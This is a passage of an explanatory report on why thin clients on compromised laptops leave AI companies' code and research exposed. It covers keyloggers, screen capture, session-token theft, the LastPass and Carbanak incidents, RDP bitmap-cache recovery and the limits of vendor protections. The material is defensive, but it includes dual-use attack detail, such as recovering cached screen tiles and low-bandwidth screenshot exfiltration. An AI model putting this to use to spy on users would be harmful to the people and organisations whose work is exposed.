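# Thin clients on compromised laptops: keylogging, token theft, screen capture and live session hijacking

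## What a thin client is and what a remote session depends on

A thin client is a program or stripped-down device that shows a person the screen or command line of a remote computer and sends that computer the person's typing and mouse movements. The files and the computing stay on the remote computer. Organisations use thin clients so that staff can work from home or a hotel without storing sensitive material on their laptops. AI companies have an added reason to use them, because their source code and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) are worth stealing and could otherwise be on a laptop that goes missing.

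The endpoint is the device in front of the user, and the remote environment is the desktop, shell or development machine in the data centre. Most people use a thin client as an application on an ordinary laptop, such as a remote desktop window, a browser tab or a terminal. There it shares the machine with the mail program, the browser, the chat application and whatever else the user has installed. Dedicated devices run little besides the connection software, and some organisations choose them as a defence.

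The 2016 *Guide to Enterprise Telework, Remote Access, and BYOD Security*, from the US standards agency NIST, treats the location of the application and its data as a central difference between remote access methods. With a virtual private network, an encrypted tunnel into the organisation's network, the application runs on the laptop and the data is sent there. With a virtual desktop, both stay on a server and the laptop receives images of the screen. In one common form, virtual desktop infrastructure (VDI), the server deletes the desktop after each session and gives the next user a clean one. Remote desktop access gives the user control of a particular PC, often the one in their own office. Programmers often use Secure Shell (SSH) instead, which provides a text-only command line.

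ND-ISAC's *The Role of VDI for CMMC* (2025), a white paper about protecting sensitive but unclassified US government information, makes the usual case for virtual desktops, which is that the endpoint becomes "merely a conduit for encrypted keyboard, video, and mouse traffic". That description is fair, but everything the user types and sees still goes through the conduit. ND-ISAC adds that virtual desktops complement endpoint security and do not remove the need for it. NIST tells organisations to assume that users' devices will become infected and to plan their controls accordingly.

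### Logging in and staying logged in

Before a session opens, the user has to prove who they are. Multi-factor login requires at least two different kinds of proof, so an attacker who has only the user's passphrase cannot log in. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2011), in guidance on remote desktop clients last updated in 2021, gives the example of a passphrase combined with a one-time random PIN from a hardware token.

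After a user logs in, the service issues a session token, a piece of data that lets later requests through without a new login. NIST's *Session Management*, part of its 2025 digital identity guidelines, explains that people who must keep presenting credentials find workarounds that defeat the purpose of asking, such as storing them for automatic reuse. Instead, the user's software and the service share a secret of at least 64 bits, and possession of that secret keeps the session alive. Browser cookies are the most common form of session token. Access tokens, a related form, let an application use services on the user's behalf, and NIST warns that they may remain valid long after the user has left.

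If the software only has to present the secret, the secret is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. Multi-factor authentication therefore protects only the login itself, and the service accepts the token for the rest of the working day. To limit the exposure, services end a session after a maximum total length or a set period of inactivity.

Many organisations also route all remote sessions through an intermediate server, called a jump host or bastion host. The machines behind it then do not have to be exposed to the internet, and the organisation can enforce its login rules and keep an audit trail in one place. However, a bastion host does little to protect the user's device. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Security Architecture Anti-patterns* that an administrator's device can be one of the easiest paths into a system even when access runs through a bastion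 host.

### A researcher and one keypress

A hypothetical researcher at an AI company has a managed laptop, which runs an agent that lets IT staff find, maintain and control it. The laptop holds no source code. To start work, she opens the thin client, logs in with a password and a hardware key, receives a session token and connects through a jump host to a development machine in a data centre. There she edits training code, reads experiment results and launches jobs on the company's computing cluster. She cannot read the model weights directly. Her jobs load them on machines she cannot log in to, and she gets back only the output.

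This is stricter than common practice. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes AI researchers' code as stored on developers' hard drives and in documentation and collaboration tools, so the example favours the thin client. The company still has a lot to lose through the thin client, because the researcher's screen shows algorithmic insights, the paper's term for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of these fit into a few lines of pseudocode, which a thief who can see the screen can copy.

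When a user types a letter into her editor, the keyboard sends the laptop a scan code, a number that identifies the physical key, and sends another when she releases the key. On Windows, according to Microsoft's *Keyboard Input Overview*, the keyboard driver translates the scan code into a virtual-key code, which has the same meaning on any make of keyboard. Windows places a message containing both codes in a system-wide queue, then moves it to the queue of the receiving program, here the thin client. The letter is still unencrypted at this point. The thin client then puts it into the remote protocol's format, encrypts it and passes it to the network.

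Anyone listening on the home Wi-Fi or the internet gets only ciphertext. Whether the jump host can read the traffic depends on the set-up. Some intermediate servers relay an encrypted stream that they cannot decrypt. Others, as NIST describes, hold a separate connection on each side and handle the unencrypted traffic between them, which makes their own security very important. The remote machine decrypts the letter and passes it to its operating system as keyboard input, and the editor inserts the character. The remote machine has no way to distinguish a letter typed by a person from one generated by a program.

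The remote machine then redraws the part of the screen that changed, compresses it, encrypts it and sends it. Over SSH, it sends text instead of an image. The thin client on the laptop decrypts the update, holds it in memory and passes it to the graphics system, which displays the letter. On a good connection, the whole process takes a fraction of a second.

On the laptop, data is readable between the keyboard and the point of encryption, and again between the point of decryption and the display. Stronger encryption cannot prevent this, because a person has to type and read unencrypted text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that a remote desktop client also shares the clipboard between the session and the laptop by default. Session data remains in the laptop's memory, and the operating system may write some of it to the page file, an area of disk used as overflow memory, where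 it stays until overwritten. Hibernation also copies memory to disk. The session token is on the laptop too, usually in the memory or storage of the browser or thin client. So while the researcher is working, some of the contents of her files are on the laptop, even though the files themselves are not.

### What an implant can reach

An implant is malicious software that an attacker keeps running on an endpoint. The level at which it runs determines how much it can read and control.

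At the lowest level, the implant runs inside one application, for example as a malicious browser extension or an editor plug-in. It can read what that application handles and act with that application's permissions. An implant in a music player would need further access to reach the researcher's code, but one with full control of the thin client, or of the browser in which the remote desktop runs, already has full access to the session.

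An implant that runs with the permissions of the user's account can generally open any file the user can, including files in which applications store tokens. On many systems it can also capture the screen and record keystrokes. It can generate input too. Microsoft's *Keyboard Input* lists a function that synthesises keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks, which accessibility and automation tools need for legitimate reasons. Apple's macOS asks for the user's consent before a program may record the screen or monitor typing, and Windows stops a program from sending input to one with higher privileges. These checks hinder an implant in the user's account, but they rely on the operating system to enforce them.

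The kernel is the core of the operating system, which runs the drivers and enforces permissions. Microsoft's *Configuration of keyboard and mouse class drivers* describes how the Windows subsystem opens every keyboard and mouse for its exclusive use, which keeps ordinary programs from reading those devices directly. That restriction doesn't stop an implant in the kernel. The implant can ordinarily read any program's memory, including the decrypted picture, the typed text and the session token, and it can falsify the information that antivirus software on the same laptop receives. It should not be able to extract a key from a separate security chip, but it can often make the chip use the key on its behalf.

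Firmware, the software on the laptop's chips that starts the machine before the operating system loads, runs below the kernel. A firmware implant can alter the operating system as it loads, which gives the implant the kernel's powers, and it can survive a disk wipe and reinstallation. Such implants take more work to build because firmware varies between laptop models. For spying on a remote session, their main advantage over kernel malware is persistence, since the kernel already has access to everything the user types and reads.

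### State-grade attackers and the five security levels

How likely a company is to face a kernel or firmware implant depends on who is attacking it. In a report on protecting model weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the scale in their later RAND report.

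| Capacity | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist or untargeted attack |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional, opportunistic attack |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal group; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Standard operation by a leading state service |
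| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation by a top state service |

A state-grade implant is one that an attacker at OC4 or OC5 builds and runs. The safe assumption is that it controls the operating system and escapes ordinary antivirus software, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Cost limits these attacks less than the budgets suggest, because a service that has already paid for its tools can use them on another target for much less than the original price. A company doesn't have to be a top priority to be attacked, because the most capable states can each run more than 100 operations a year at the OC4 level.

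*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also uses the OC5 attacker in its threat model for AI companies. This attacker has about 1,000 people working for years, up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades. The standard is a preliminary draft from a task force that includes security staff from the leading AI companies. The assets it covers include model weights, as well as research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable models. The researcher has this kind of research and software on her screen all day.

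The table's headcounts and budgets may now be too high. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI as of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more broadly available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. A small team today may be able to do what the table assigns to a larger one.

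RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to its attacker capacities, OC1 to OC5. An SL1 system can probably stop OC1 attackers, an SL2 system can probably stop most OC2 operations, and so on. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, saying such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

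The researcher's company meets some of these requirements. Storing weights only on servers is an SL2 measure, and letting staff use them only through an interface that makes copying difficult is an SL3 measure. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes much further. It would keep the weights in isolated enclaves where nobody may write code interactively and only tested, signed code runs. It would also allow access to the surrounding network only from physically hardened rooms, which rules out working from a laptop at home.

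## Why the remote environment cannot tell the user from the implant

The researcher's development machine carries out a command if it arrives in a session that she opened. How safe that rule is depends on her laptop, for reasons that fit into three premises:

1. Everything the remote environment learns about the user arrives through the laptop.
2. An implant with full control of the laptop can read, produce and use whatever the laptop can.
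3. A check whose evidence passes only through the laptop therefore gives the same result for the user and for the implant.

If all three hold, the session deserves no more trust than the laptop.

*Extending the Trusted Path in Client-Server Interaction*, a paper about transactions made from an ordinary PC, notes that the server application never deals with the user directly, only with the PC. The same is true of a remote environment behind a thin client. The network adds some evidence of who is connecting, such as the address the connection comes from, but an implant on the laptop has the same address as the user.

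Scott Culp of Microsoft described the implant's power in one of his "10 Immutable Laws of Security": if an attacker can alter the operating system on your computer, "it's not your computer anymore". The implant may be unable to copy keys held in separate security hardware, but if it can use them, the remote environment still cannot tell it from the user.

The third premise rests mostly on logic. A check receives messages and returns "accept" or "refuse". If the implant can send the same messages that the user's software would have sent, even an elaborate check returns the same answer, and adding a second check on those messages doesn't help. A careless implant may still send different messages and be detected.

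*A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) proves a formal version of this. In its model, a human communicates with an honest server through a dishonest computer. The human can remember and compare messages and make up random values, but cannot do cryptography unaided. Some versions add a trusted device, which can be as simple as a printed sheet of codes. If the human has no trusted device and shares no secret with the server beforehand, no protocol can give them a confidential channel, or an authentic one on which the computer cannot pass off its own messages as theirs. A password is a shared secret only until the user types it, because the compromised laptop then has it too.

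The company can be no more confident in the researcher's session than it is in her laptop, and it usually won't know whether the laptop is compromised. The limits on her account still apply to an implant in her session, so the implant can't open the model weights directly, because she can't.

### Browse-up and the clean source principle

The NCSC lists this arrangement first among its six anti-patterns, which are common designs that don't work. It calls administering a system from a less trusted device "browse-up". The NCSC says that an organisation cannot have confidence in a system's integrity if it lacks confidence in the devices people use to administer or operate that system.

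The NCSC also counts any device used to browse the web or read external email as untrusted, so an administrator who opens a remote desktop or shell from the same environment as their browser is browsing up. The guidance is mainly about administrators. The researcher is not one, but she edits training code and launches jobs on the cluster, which gives her a good deal of power over the system, and she does this from the laptop she also uses for mail and chat.

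According to the NCSC, a jump host cannot "inject" trust into actions that come from an untrusted device, although it is a common misconception that it can. The jump host receives only what the laptop sends. When the device is less trusted, it is also reasonable to assume that the attacker already has the jump host's credentials. Two-factor login does not solve the problem either, because malware can hijack a remote desktop or shell connection after login and perform extra actions in the administrator's name, much as criminals hijack online banking sessions. The NCSC still values jump hosts for monitoring.

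Microsoft reaches the same conclusion from a more general rule, the clean source principle, which requires "all security dependencies to be as trustworthy as the object being secured" (*Success criteria for privileged access strategy*). A security dependency is anything that controls the object. The researcher's laptop controls her session, which controls part of the development machine, so the laptop is a dependency of that machine and must be at least as trustworthy. Microsoft's *Implementing Secure Administrative Hosts* applies the rule to administrators' computers, which organisations must configure and protect to the same degree as the systems those computers manage.

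Microsoft makes an exception for everyday business, where staff and partners may use unmanaged devices because the assets are of relatively low value. It refuses to extend the exception to sensitive roles, although it accepts that the owner of an asset may choose to take the risk. An AI company could invoke the exception by classifying its training code as an everyday business asset, but that classification would be hard to reconcile with spending money to keep the code off laptops.

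Shamir (2024), a researcher at a firm that tests companies' defences by breaking into them, applies the principle along a whole chain in *The Security Principle Every Attacker Needs to Follow*. If A controls B and B controls C, then A controls C. For example, whoever controls a workstation that connects to a server through a jump host can control the session, and through it the server. He concludes that the session to the jump host has to start from a dedicated, hardened workstation.

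Shamir adds that controlling one dependency may not be enough, since an attacker has to control both login factors when an account requires two. This is easier on a compromised laptop, because the user supplies both factors herself and the implant can wait until she has.

An attacker who controls a workstation can use the user's credentials and privileges while the user is logged on. Privileged access management (PAM) software, which grants administrators temporary rights and records their sessions, cannot reliably detect this on its own. Microsoft's *Privileged access* guidance draws on the company's own incident investigations to reject the claim, sometimes made by PAM vendors, that PAM makes up for an untrusted device. Microsoft sells device management tools, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the NCSC, a government body that sells no such tools, gives much the same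 advice about jump hosts.

### Objections from encryption, hardware keys and hardened servers

Encryption protects a thin client's messages as they travel between the laptop and the remote environment. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, set out the standard threat model for internet protocols, which assumes that attackers have not compromised the computers at either end. In a passage that Arkko (2019) quotes in *Internet Threat Model*, they call protection without that assumption "extraordinarily difficult". Arkko argues that a threat model limited to communications security is becoming outdated. For the thin client, encryption guarantees that commands come from the laptop, but it can't show whether the user or the implant sent them.

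Hardware keys are a better objection, because the key is a separate device and the implant cannot forge its signature. But the FIDO Alliance (2022), the industry body that publishes the standards for this kind of login, lists among its security assumptions that the user's device and the software involved "act as trustworthy agents of the user". It says that only very limited guarantees are possible when malicious code runs on the device.

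The FIDO Alliance distinguishes attacks that succeed once and then let the attacker impersonate the user indefinitely, without her device, from attacks that need the user or her device every time. If the implant can use the key but not copy it, the first kind is ruled out, and the user may recover full control of the key by removing the malware. A device-bound token brings a similar benefit after login, because a stolen token is useless on another machine. But the implant is on the laptop that she uses every working day, so needing her device each time does little to limit the attacker.

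Many keys also require a touch, which software on the laptop cannot fake. Suppose the researcher touches her key at nine o'clock and an hour of commands follows. The key signs a challenge, a fresh random value from the login service. The signature shows that the key was present and someone touched it at nine, but it does not cover the later commands. The FIDO Alliance treats the abuse of a session after a successful login as a separate threat. Malware can also request a signature for a login the researcher did not intend, and she may touch the key anyway.

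Requiring a touch for every command would not solve this, even if the user tolerated it, because a key without a screen cannot show her what she is approving. The FIDO Alliance's remedy is transaction confirmation, which shows the user the details of an action on a secure display before she consents. The service must request it and the key must support it.

Hardening the remote machine doesn't stop an implant on the laptop. Patches and strict configuration keep attackers from exploiting flaws in the server, but the implant doesn't need those flaws. *Decryptable to Your Eyes (2011)*, a paper on protecting online banking, assumes an encrypted connection and a server immune to every attack. Malware on the user's computer can still capture her password and one-time code, show her a genuine-looking page while it sends money elsewhere, or take over the session just after she logs in. The server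 carries out the implant's commands because they arrive as commands from an authenticated user.

Keeping files off the laptop protects them if someone steals it while it is switched off, but much less against a running implant, which can reach them through the session. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Access Workstations* warns that if a secure workstation runs as a virtual machine inside an everyday computer, an attacker who compromises the everyday computer could compromise the secure one too. It recommends running the everyday system inside the secure one instead. A remote desktop window on an ordinary laptop has the same weakness, even though the secure machine is in a data centre.

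In its guidance on secure administration, the Australian Signals Directorate rates a virtual administration machine reached from a physical everyday workstation as "not preferred", because an attacker can use key logging, saved passwords or stolen password hashes to get from the workstation to the virtual machine. The researcher's set-up is close to this. The agency's preferred virtual arrangement also uses a thin client, but the everyday workstation is remote too. Presumably this is safer because email and browsing no longer happen on the device in front of the user. Even so, the agency says that virtualisation does not give the same benefit as a physically separate workstation.

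### Protection against a compromised server

Some remote desktop security features protect against a compromised remote computer rather than a compromised laptop, although their names suggest they would help here. By default, Windows Remote Desktop sends the user's credentials to the computer she connects to. Microsoft's *Securing remote connections* describes how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker compromises an ordinary employee's PC and causes a fault, such as a slowdown, so that the employee calls the helpdesk. When a technician connects with a powerful account, the attacker collects the technician's credentials from the PC's memory.

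Microsoft's *Remote Credential Guard* documentation describes a way to keep the user's credentials off the remote computer. When that computer needs to prove her identity to another system, it passes the request back to the device she is connecting from. An attacker on the remote computer can act as the user only during the session or for a limited time afterwards. In Restricted Admin mode, the remote session uses the remote computer's own identity to reach other systems, so an attacker there cannot act as the user at all. Microsoft recommends this mode for helpdesks.

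Both features are designed for users whose own device is uncompromised. For the researcher, Remote Credential Guard would keep her credentials on the laptop, where the implant is. The terminology can be confusing. Microsoft's page warns about connecting to an "already compromised client", but the client there is the employee's PC, which the helpdesk is connecting to. A buyer comparing such features should ask which end of the connection the attacker is assumed to control.

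### An implant confined to one application

The argument assumes that the implant has full control of the laptop, but many implants have less. If the researcher's remote session runs in its own program and the implant is a browser extension that cannot reach outside the browser, the implant can't read or control the session. In that case the argument doesn't apply, and the session may deserve more trust than the browser.

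The remote environment cannot tell an implant from the user if the implant controls the thin client or the user's account. *Extending the Trusted Path in Client-Server Interaction* assumes that no malware runs with administrator rights, and still finds that malware can falsify what the user sees. The FIDO Alliance expects that malicious code with only the user's privileges can probably undermine applications' secure connections on traditional multi-user systems. A company facing a state-grade attacker should assume an implant that starts in one application will spread beyond it.

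### What would defeat each premise

The first premise no longer holds when evidence comes from another device. *Securing Interactive Sessions Using Mobile Device through Visual Channel and Visual Inspection (2010)* proposes a phone-like device with a camera that reads barcodes off the untrusted computer's screen. The device has no direct link to the server, and the design also avoids giving it an internet connection during transactions, so that it and the computer cannot coordinate an attack. Out-of-band confirmation, where the user approves an action on a separate device, uses the same idea.

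Basin and colleagues worked out what a small trusted device can do for authenticity and secrecy. To send an authentic message of her own choosing, the user can type it into the untrusted computer, which passes it to the device. The device displays the message and a short code, computed with a key it shares with the server. She checks the message and, if it is correct, types in the code, which lets the server verify that the computer has not changed the message. But the computer can still read it, so to keep an arbitrary message secret, she has to enter it into the trusted device itself. A secret reply also has to reach her through that device.

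A separate device can confirm that the researcher wants to launch a particular job, but it cannot hide her source code from the laptop unless she types and reads it on that device, which would then be her real workstation. Secret codes agreed beforehand can remove the need for a trusted device, as when a voter types a code from a printed sheet instead of a candidate's name. But each code works only once and stands for a message fixed in advance, so nobody could write software this way.

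The second premise fails if the attacker cannot alter the software on the laptop. The company then needs proof from the hardware of what is running (attestation), since a compromised operating system can report whatever the attacker likes. *Fidelius (2018)*, a research prototype, protects a smaller part of the machine. Hardware dongles connect the keyboard and display to an enclave, a protected area of the processor, so that the user's input and output can bypass a compromised browser. The design relies on a secure enclave and a safe setup. To prevent an attacker from faking a dongle or the enclave, either the user exchanges keys before anyone has compromised the computer, or the dongles and the enclave prove to each other that they are genuine.

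The third premise is open to a statistical objection. The implant can present the same credentials as the researcher, but the commands it chooses may differ from hers in timing, order or purpose. Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* recommends continuous monitoring for anomalous activity on sensitive accounts, alongside checks on the device. Such monitoring yields a probability of compromise, which depends on how much the attacker does. Copying a large repository at three in the morning would stand out, but an implant that has watched the researcher for weeks and adds one plausible command to a busy afternoon would be much harder to detect.

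## Recording keystrokes and the screen

The simplest attack is for an implant to record what the user types and sees and send the record to the attacker, without changing anything. The remote environment receives only the commands the user meant to send, from her own device and during her normal hours, so its logs contain no trace of the theft. Any evidence is on the laptop or in its network traffic.

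### What typing and screen images give away

A keylogger records keystrokes, including passwords, PINs, commands, chat messages and any code the user types. The record is hard to read by itself because it includes every typing mistake and correction. It also doesn't show where the cursor was, so a change in the middle of a long file appears as a fragment without context. The keylogger misses text that the user pastes, text that the editor completes, and everything that other people wrote.

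Screen images show most of what a keylogger misses, because they capture whatever the user opens, including colleagues' code, internal documents and graphs of results. They usually miss passwords, which login forms display as dots, but the keylogger records those. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns about both methods in its guidance on remote desktop clients. Its examples include malware that detects a remote desktop session and takes screen captures at set intervals.

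Multi-factor login makes a logged password much less useful. A one-time code soon expires, so an attacker who reads the log hours later cannot use it, although one watching live might be quick enough. A hardware key stores its secret internally, so a keylogger cannot capture it, though it can capture any PIN the user types to unlock the key.

These defences don't protect the work itself. If the researcher types a new training method into her editor, a rival can read it in the log without logging in to anything. The company can make a stolen password useless by changing it the same day, but the rival will still know the method.

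### The LastPass keylogger

LastPass makes a password manager, which stores a user's passwords in an encrypted vault that opens with one master password. In August 2022, attackers compromised the computers of two LastPass employees. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, later fined the company's UK arm £1.2 million. Most of the following account comes from the ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025).

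One victim was a LastPass software developer with a company MacBook. After the developer logged in with multi-factor authentication, the attacker used that access to enter the company's cloud-based development environment and copy 14 of about 200 source code repositories. LastPass never found out how the attacker got into the laptop, partly because the attacker had tampered with the evidence and a scheduled operating system upgrade happened at the same time. Toubba (2023), the company's chief executive, wrote in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* that the development environment contained no customer data. But the stolen code included an encrypted copy of a key to the customer backups.

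Only four senior engineers could decrypt that key, and they kept the means to do so in their work vaults. On 12 August an attacker broke into one engineer's home desktop through Plex, a media streaming program with a known high-risk flaw. The engineer also used this computer to open the work vault. The attacker installed a keylogger. In an update quoted in TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineer's home computer*, LastPass said the keylogger captured the master password "as it was entered, after the employee authenticated with MFA".

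To open the vault from another computer, the attacker needed to get past multi-factor login as well as enter the password. According to the ICO, the attacker did this with a stolen trusted-device cookie, which marks a device as already verified. The vault contained the decryption key and an access key for the cloud storage. Over the following weeks the attacker downloaded the backup database, including personal data on about 1.6 million UK customers. The passwords in customers' vaults remained encrypted under each customer's master password, and the ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read them.

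Toubba said that information from the first break-in helped identify targets for the second, but the ICO said it had no evidence confirming that a single person or group was responsible for both.

LastPass, like a thin client, makes data readable on the user's device. It encrypts and decrypts vaults only there, so its servers never hold the readable contents, but anyone who controls the device can read them. In guidance quoted by the ICO, the NCSC warns that someone who has compromised a personal device could read company data without much difficulty while the browser displays it.

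The case also shows that one exposed secret can defeat strict controls on remote access. LastPass told the ICO that employees could reach its internal network remotely only from a company laptop, over a virtual private network with multi-factor login. But they could open their work vaults from a home computer, and one of those vaults contained the keys to the backups. A company that gives its researchers a well-secured thin client should check where else they type the passwords that protect it.

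### Carbanak's recordings of bank staff

The LastPass keylogger was useful to the attacker because it captured a password. Attackers can also learn from watching people work, as they did in Carbanak, a criminal campaign against banks that began in 2013. The main early account is *The Great Bank Robbery*, which the antivirus company Kaspersky published on its research site, Securelist, in 2015.

The attackers sent infected email attachments to bank employees, then moved through the bank's network until they reached computers they could use to get money out. They did not necessarily know how a particular bank worked, so their malware recorded videos of infected computers' screens. The picture quality was relatively poor, but the videos and logged keystrokes together were enough for the attackers to understand what the staff were doing. They then made cash machines pay out on command, sent transfers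 through the SWIFT interbank network, or altered account databases to create fake balances.

Each robbery took two to four months from the first infection to cashing out. Kaspersky estimated losses of $2.5 million to about $10 million per bank and said the total could be as high as $1 billion. That total looks like an upper limit, since it would require 100 banks to lose $10 million each. Kaspersky knew of up to 100 targets and said the criminals stole money from at least half of the financial institutions among them.

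Analysts at the security firm FireEye later obtained the malware's source code and the operators' tools. *CARBANAK Week Part One* (Bailey and Bennett, 2019) describes one application for managing the videos and another for playing them back, which suggests that the operators routinely watched the recordings. Bailey concluded that they studied the videos to learn how bank employees worked, and that this let them insert fraudulent transactions that the banks' verification processes did not detect (quoted in SearchSecurity's *Carbanak malware was recording video of victims' desktops*).

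This makes it less likely that a company could recognise an implant by its unusual commands. The Carbanak attackers were also well below the level of a state service. Securelist reports that they used no previously unknown software flaws and that the campaign was "not strictly speaking Advanced". A state service should be able to do at least as well.

### One day of the researcher's screen

Suppose an implant on the researcher's laptop takes a screenshot every 5 seconds during the six hours a day she spends in the thin client. That produces 4,320 images a day, or 432 MB at 100 kB each.

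That is an average of 20 kB per second, well below what a video call normally uses, so an alarm triggered only by unusually large uploads would probably miss it. A month of 20 working days produces about 8.6 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Keystrokes add very little to this. If she presses 30,000 keys in a day and the implant uses three or four bytes for each, the day's log is about the size of one screenshot.

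How much code the images contain depends on how she works. If she brings up a new screenful of 50 lines once a minute, the day's record has up to 360 screenfuls, or 18,000 lines, many of them repeated. It also includes the settings of the jobs she launches, graphs of their results, the design documents she reads and her colleagues' comments on them. A rival may be able to use these together to learn which ideas worked and which didn't, which is hard to learn from the code alone.

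The record would not contain the model weights, which are worth more to a thief who wants a working copy of the model. It would also lack the files she never opened and any code she scrolled past between two screenshots. The code it does contain is in pictures, which the attacker has to convert to text, and a misread character or a missing file can stop a program from running. This is a real obstacle for someone who wants to run the company's exact code, but only a small one for someone who wants to know how its methods work.

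### Scrambling keystrokes

The laptop has to handle readable text, so companies that sell virtual desktops have tried to hide that text from other programs on the laptop. One of them, Citrix, acknowledges that a compromised laptop can capture a session's keystrokes and whatever is on the screen. Its App Protection add-on controls access to the operating system functions that programs use to read the keyboard or capture the screen.

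Citrix claims that App Protection encrypts keystrokes before a keylogger can get them from the operating system or its kernel, so that the keylogger records gibberish. Citrix's *App Protection features* extends the claim to the company's login windows, where users type their passwords. The company also claims protection against custom-built hacking tools. But a disclaimer in *Configure App Protection* says that new ways of capturing screens and logging keys might emerge, and that Citrix "can't guarantee full protection in specific configurations and deployments".

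If the claims are right, App Protection should stop an ordinary keylogger that runs with the user's permissions. It is much less likely to stop an implant that controls the kernel, because it is itself software on the laptop. An implant with equal or greater privileges can interfere with it or read the keystrokes before App Protection encrypts them.

An implant inside the thin client may also be able to read keystrokes, since the client presumably has to recover them in readable form before sending them on. Citrix (2023) announced a defence for its Windows client against DLL injection, one way of planting such an implant. In DLL injection, an attacker makes a program load a file of malicious code, which then runs with the program's own access.

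App Protection scrambles keystrokes only while a protected window is in focus. If the company protects only the remote desktop, a keylogger can still record what the researcher types into her chat program or an ordinary browser window. App Protection would not have protected the LastPass engineer, who typed the master password into a password manager on a home computer.

Microsoft announced a public preview of a newer design for its own virtual desktops in *Keyboard Input Protection for Windows 365 and Azure Virtual Desktop* (Kasarabada, 2025). A driver in the laptop's kernel encrypts each keystroke, and only the remote machine can decrypt it. If this works as Microsoft describes, an implant confined to the thin client gets nothing readable from the keyboard.

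Kasarabada claims that sensitive data "never appears in clear text on the endpoint device". That is hard to accept for a laptop with a kernel implant, because an ordinary keyboard sends unencrypted scan codes. An implant that reads them before Microsoft's driver encrypts them gets the text. Kasarabada also says that the driver stops screen scrapers (malware that copies the display), but the mechanism described in the announcement covers only the keyboard.

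The feature needs a physical Windows 11 device with a TPM 2.0 security chip and does not support Macs, phones or web browsers, according to Microsoft's *Windows Cloud IO Protection*. Once an administrator turns it on, the remote desktop refuses connections from laptops without the driver.

Scrambling keystrokes does little to protect the researcher's code if the implant can still capture the screen, because her editor displays each character as she types it. It mainly helps protect passwords, which are masked on screen.

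### Blocking and marking screen images

Citrix's App Protection also blocks screen capture. Citrix claims that a program trying to copy a protected window gets a grey area or nothing. This protection is active only while the window is on the screen, so the user can minimise the window and take screenshots of other things.

Microsoft's equivalent is screen capture protection. An administrator turns it on for the remote machine, and the client on the laptop enforces it by blanking the remote desktop in screenshots and shared screens. A stricter setting also blocks capture by programs on the remote machine. Microsoft's *Configuring screen capture protection for Azure Virtual Desktop* claims without qualification that the client will hide content from malicious software that may be capturing the screen.

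Microsoft is more careful in *Enable screen capture protection in Azure Virtual Desktop & Windows 365*, which says that the feature prevents capture "through standard OS features and APIs" and does not match digital rights management, the stronger copy protection that film distributors use. APIs are functions that the operating system offers to programs. The feature should therefore stop an implant that takes screenshots through these functions, but Microsoft does not promise that it will stop one that reads the decrypted picture from the client's memory, as a kernel implant ordinarily can.

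The protection is weaker on Macs, where Microsoft says some applications might not fully respect it because of restrictions in macOS. Microsoft recommends Windows laptops for highly sensitive content. It also advises administrators to stop the session and the laptop from sharing clipboards, drives and printers, because users could otherwise copy material out without a screenshot.

No software on the laptop can stop someone from photographing the display. Microsoft offers watermarking, which covers the remote desktop with faint QR codes, to help trace leaked photos. Microsoft's *Watermarking in Azure Virtual Desktop* explains that each code contains an identifier for the connection or the device. An administrator can scan the code in a photo and look up the session it came from.

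Watermarking may deter an employee from selling photographs, but it doesn't stop an implant from taking screenshots. It helps only if the company obtains the images, and a state service has little reason to publish them. The attacker can also retype code from a screenshot, which produces a copy without the watermark. If a marked image does surface, its QR code identifies the researcher's session but doesn't show whether she or an implant took the picture, so investigators could blame the wrong person.

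Microsoft also doesn't apply watermarks when a user opens a single remote application instead of a whole desktop, or connects directly with the older Remote Desktop Connection program.

These tools are still worth using because they hinder common malware and prevent accidents, such as an employee sharing the wrong window in a video meeting. RAND also requires controls on screen capture. A company that expects state-grade implants should rely on these tools only against weaker attackers.

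### Pictures left on the disk

An implant may be able to recover parts of Remote Desktop sessions that took place before it was installed. To make Remote Desktop faster, Windows saves small tiles of the remote screen in a bitmap cache on the laptop's disk and reuses them in later connections. According to *What Your RDP Sessions Leave Behind*, by the security vendor SCYTHE, the cache is on by default, the tiles stay on the disk after the session ends, and reading them takes no administrator rights.

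An attacker can piece the tiles together. The result is often incomplete, but according to SCYTHE even partial images can reveal credentials and sensitive documents. An implant with only the researcher's account permissions might therefore recover parts of sessions that she closed before the infection. If she uses only SSH, there is no such cache, because SSH sends text.

An administrator can turn the cache off through Group Policy, the Windows system for managing settings across many computers, though this may slow connections. Deleting the existing cache files is also sensible, since a new setting may leave old tiles in place. SCYTHE recommends monitoring the cache folder for unexpected access. It adds that an empty cache on a computer with a long history of Remote Desktop use is worth investigating, because an intruder may have deleted the files to hide their activity.

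The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives advice on the other places where session data can remain:

- **Page file:** Windows can overwrite it at shutdown, although this is only partly effective on solid state drives. Encrypting the whole disk, or the page file itself, is an alternative.
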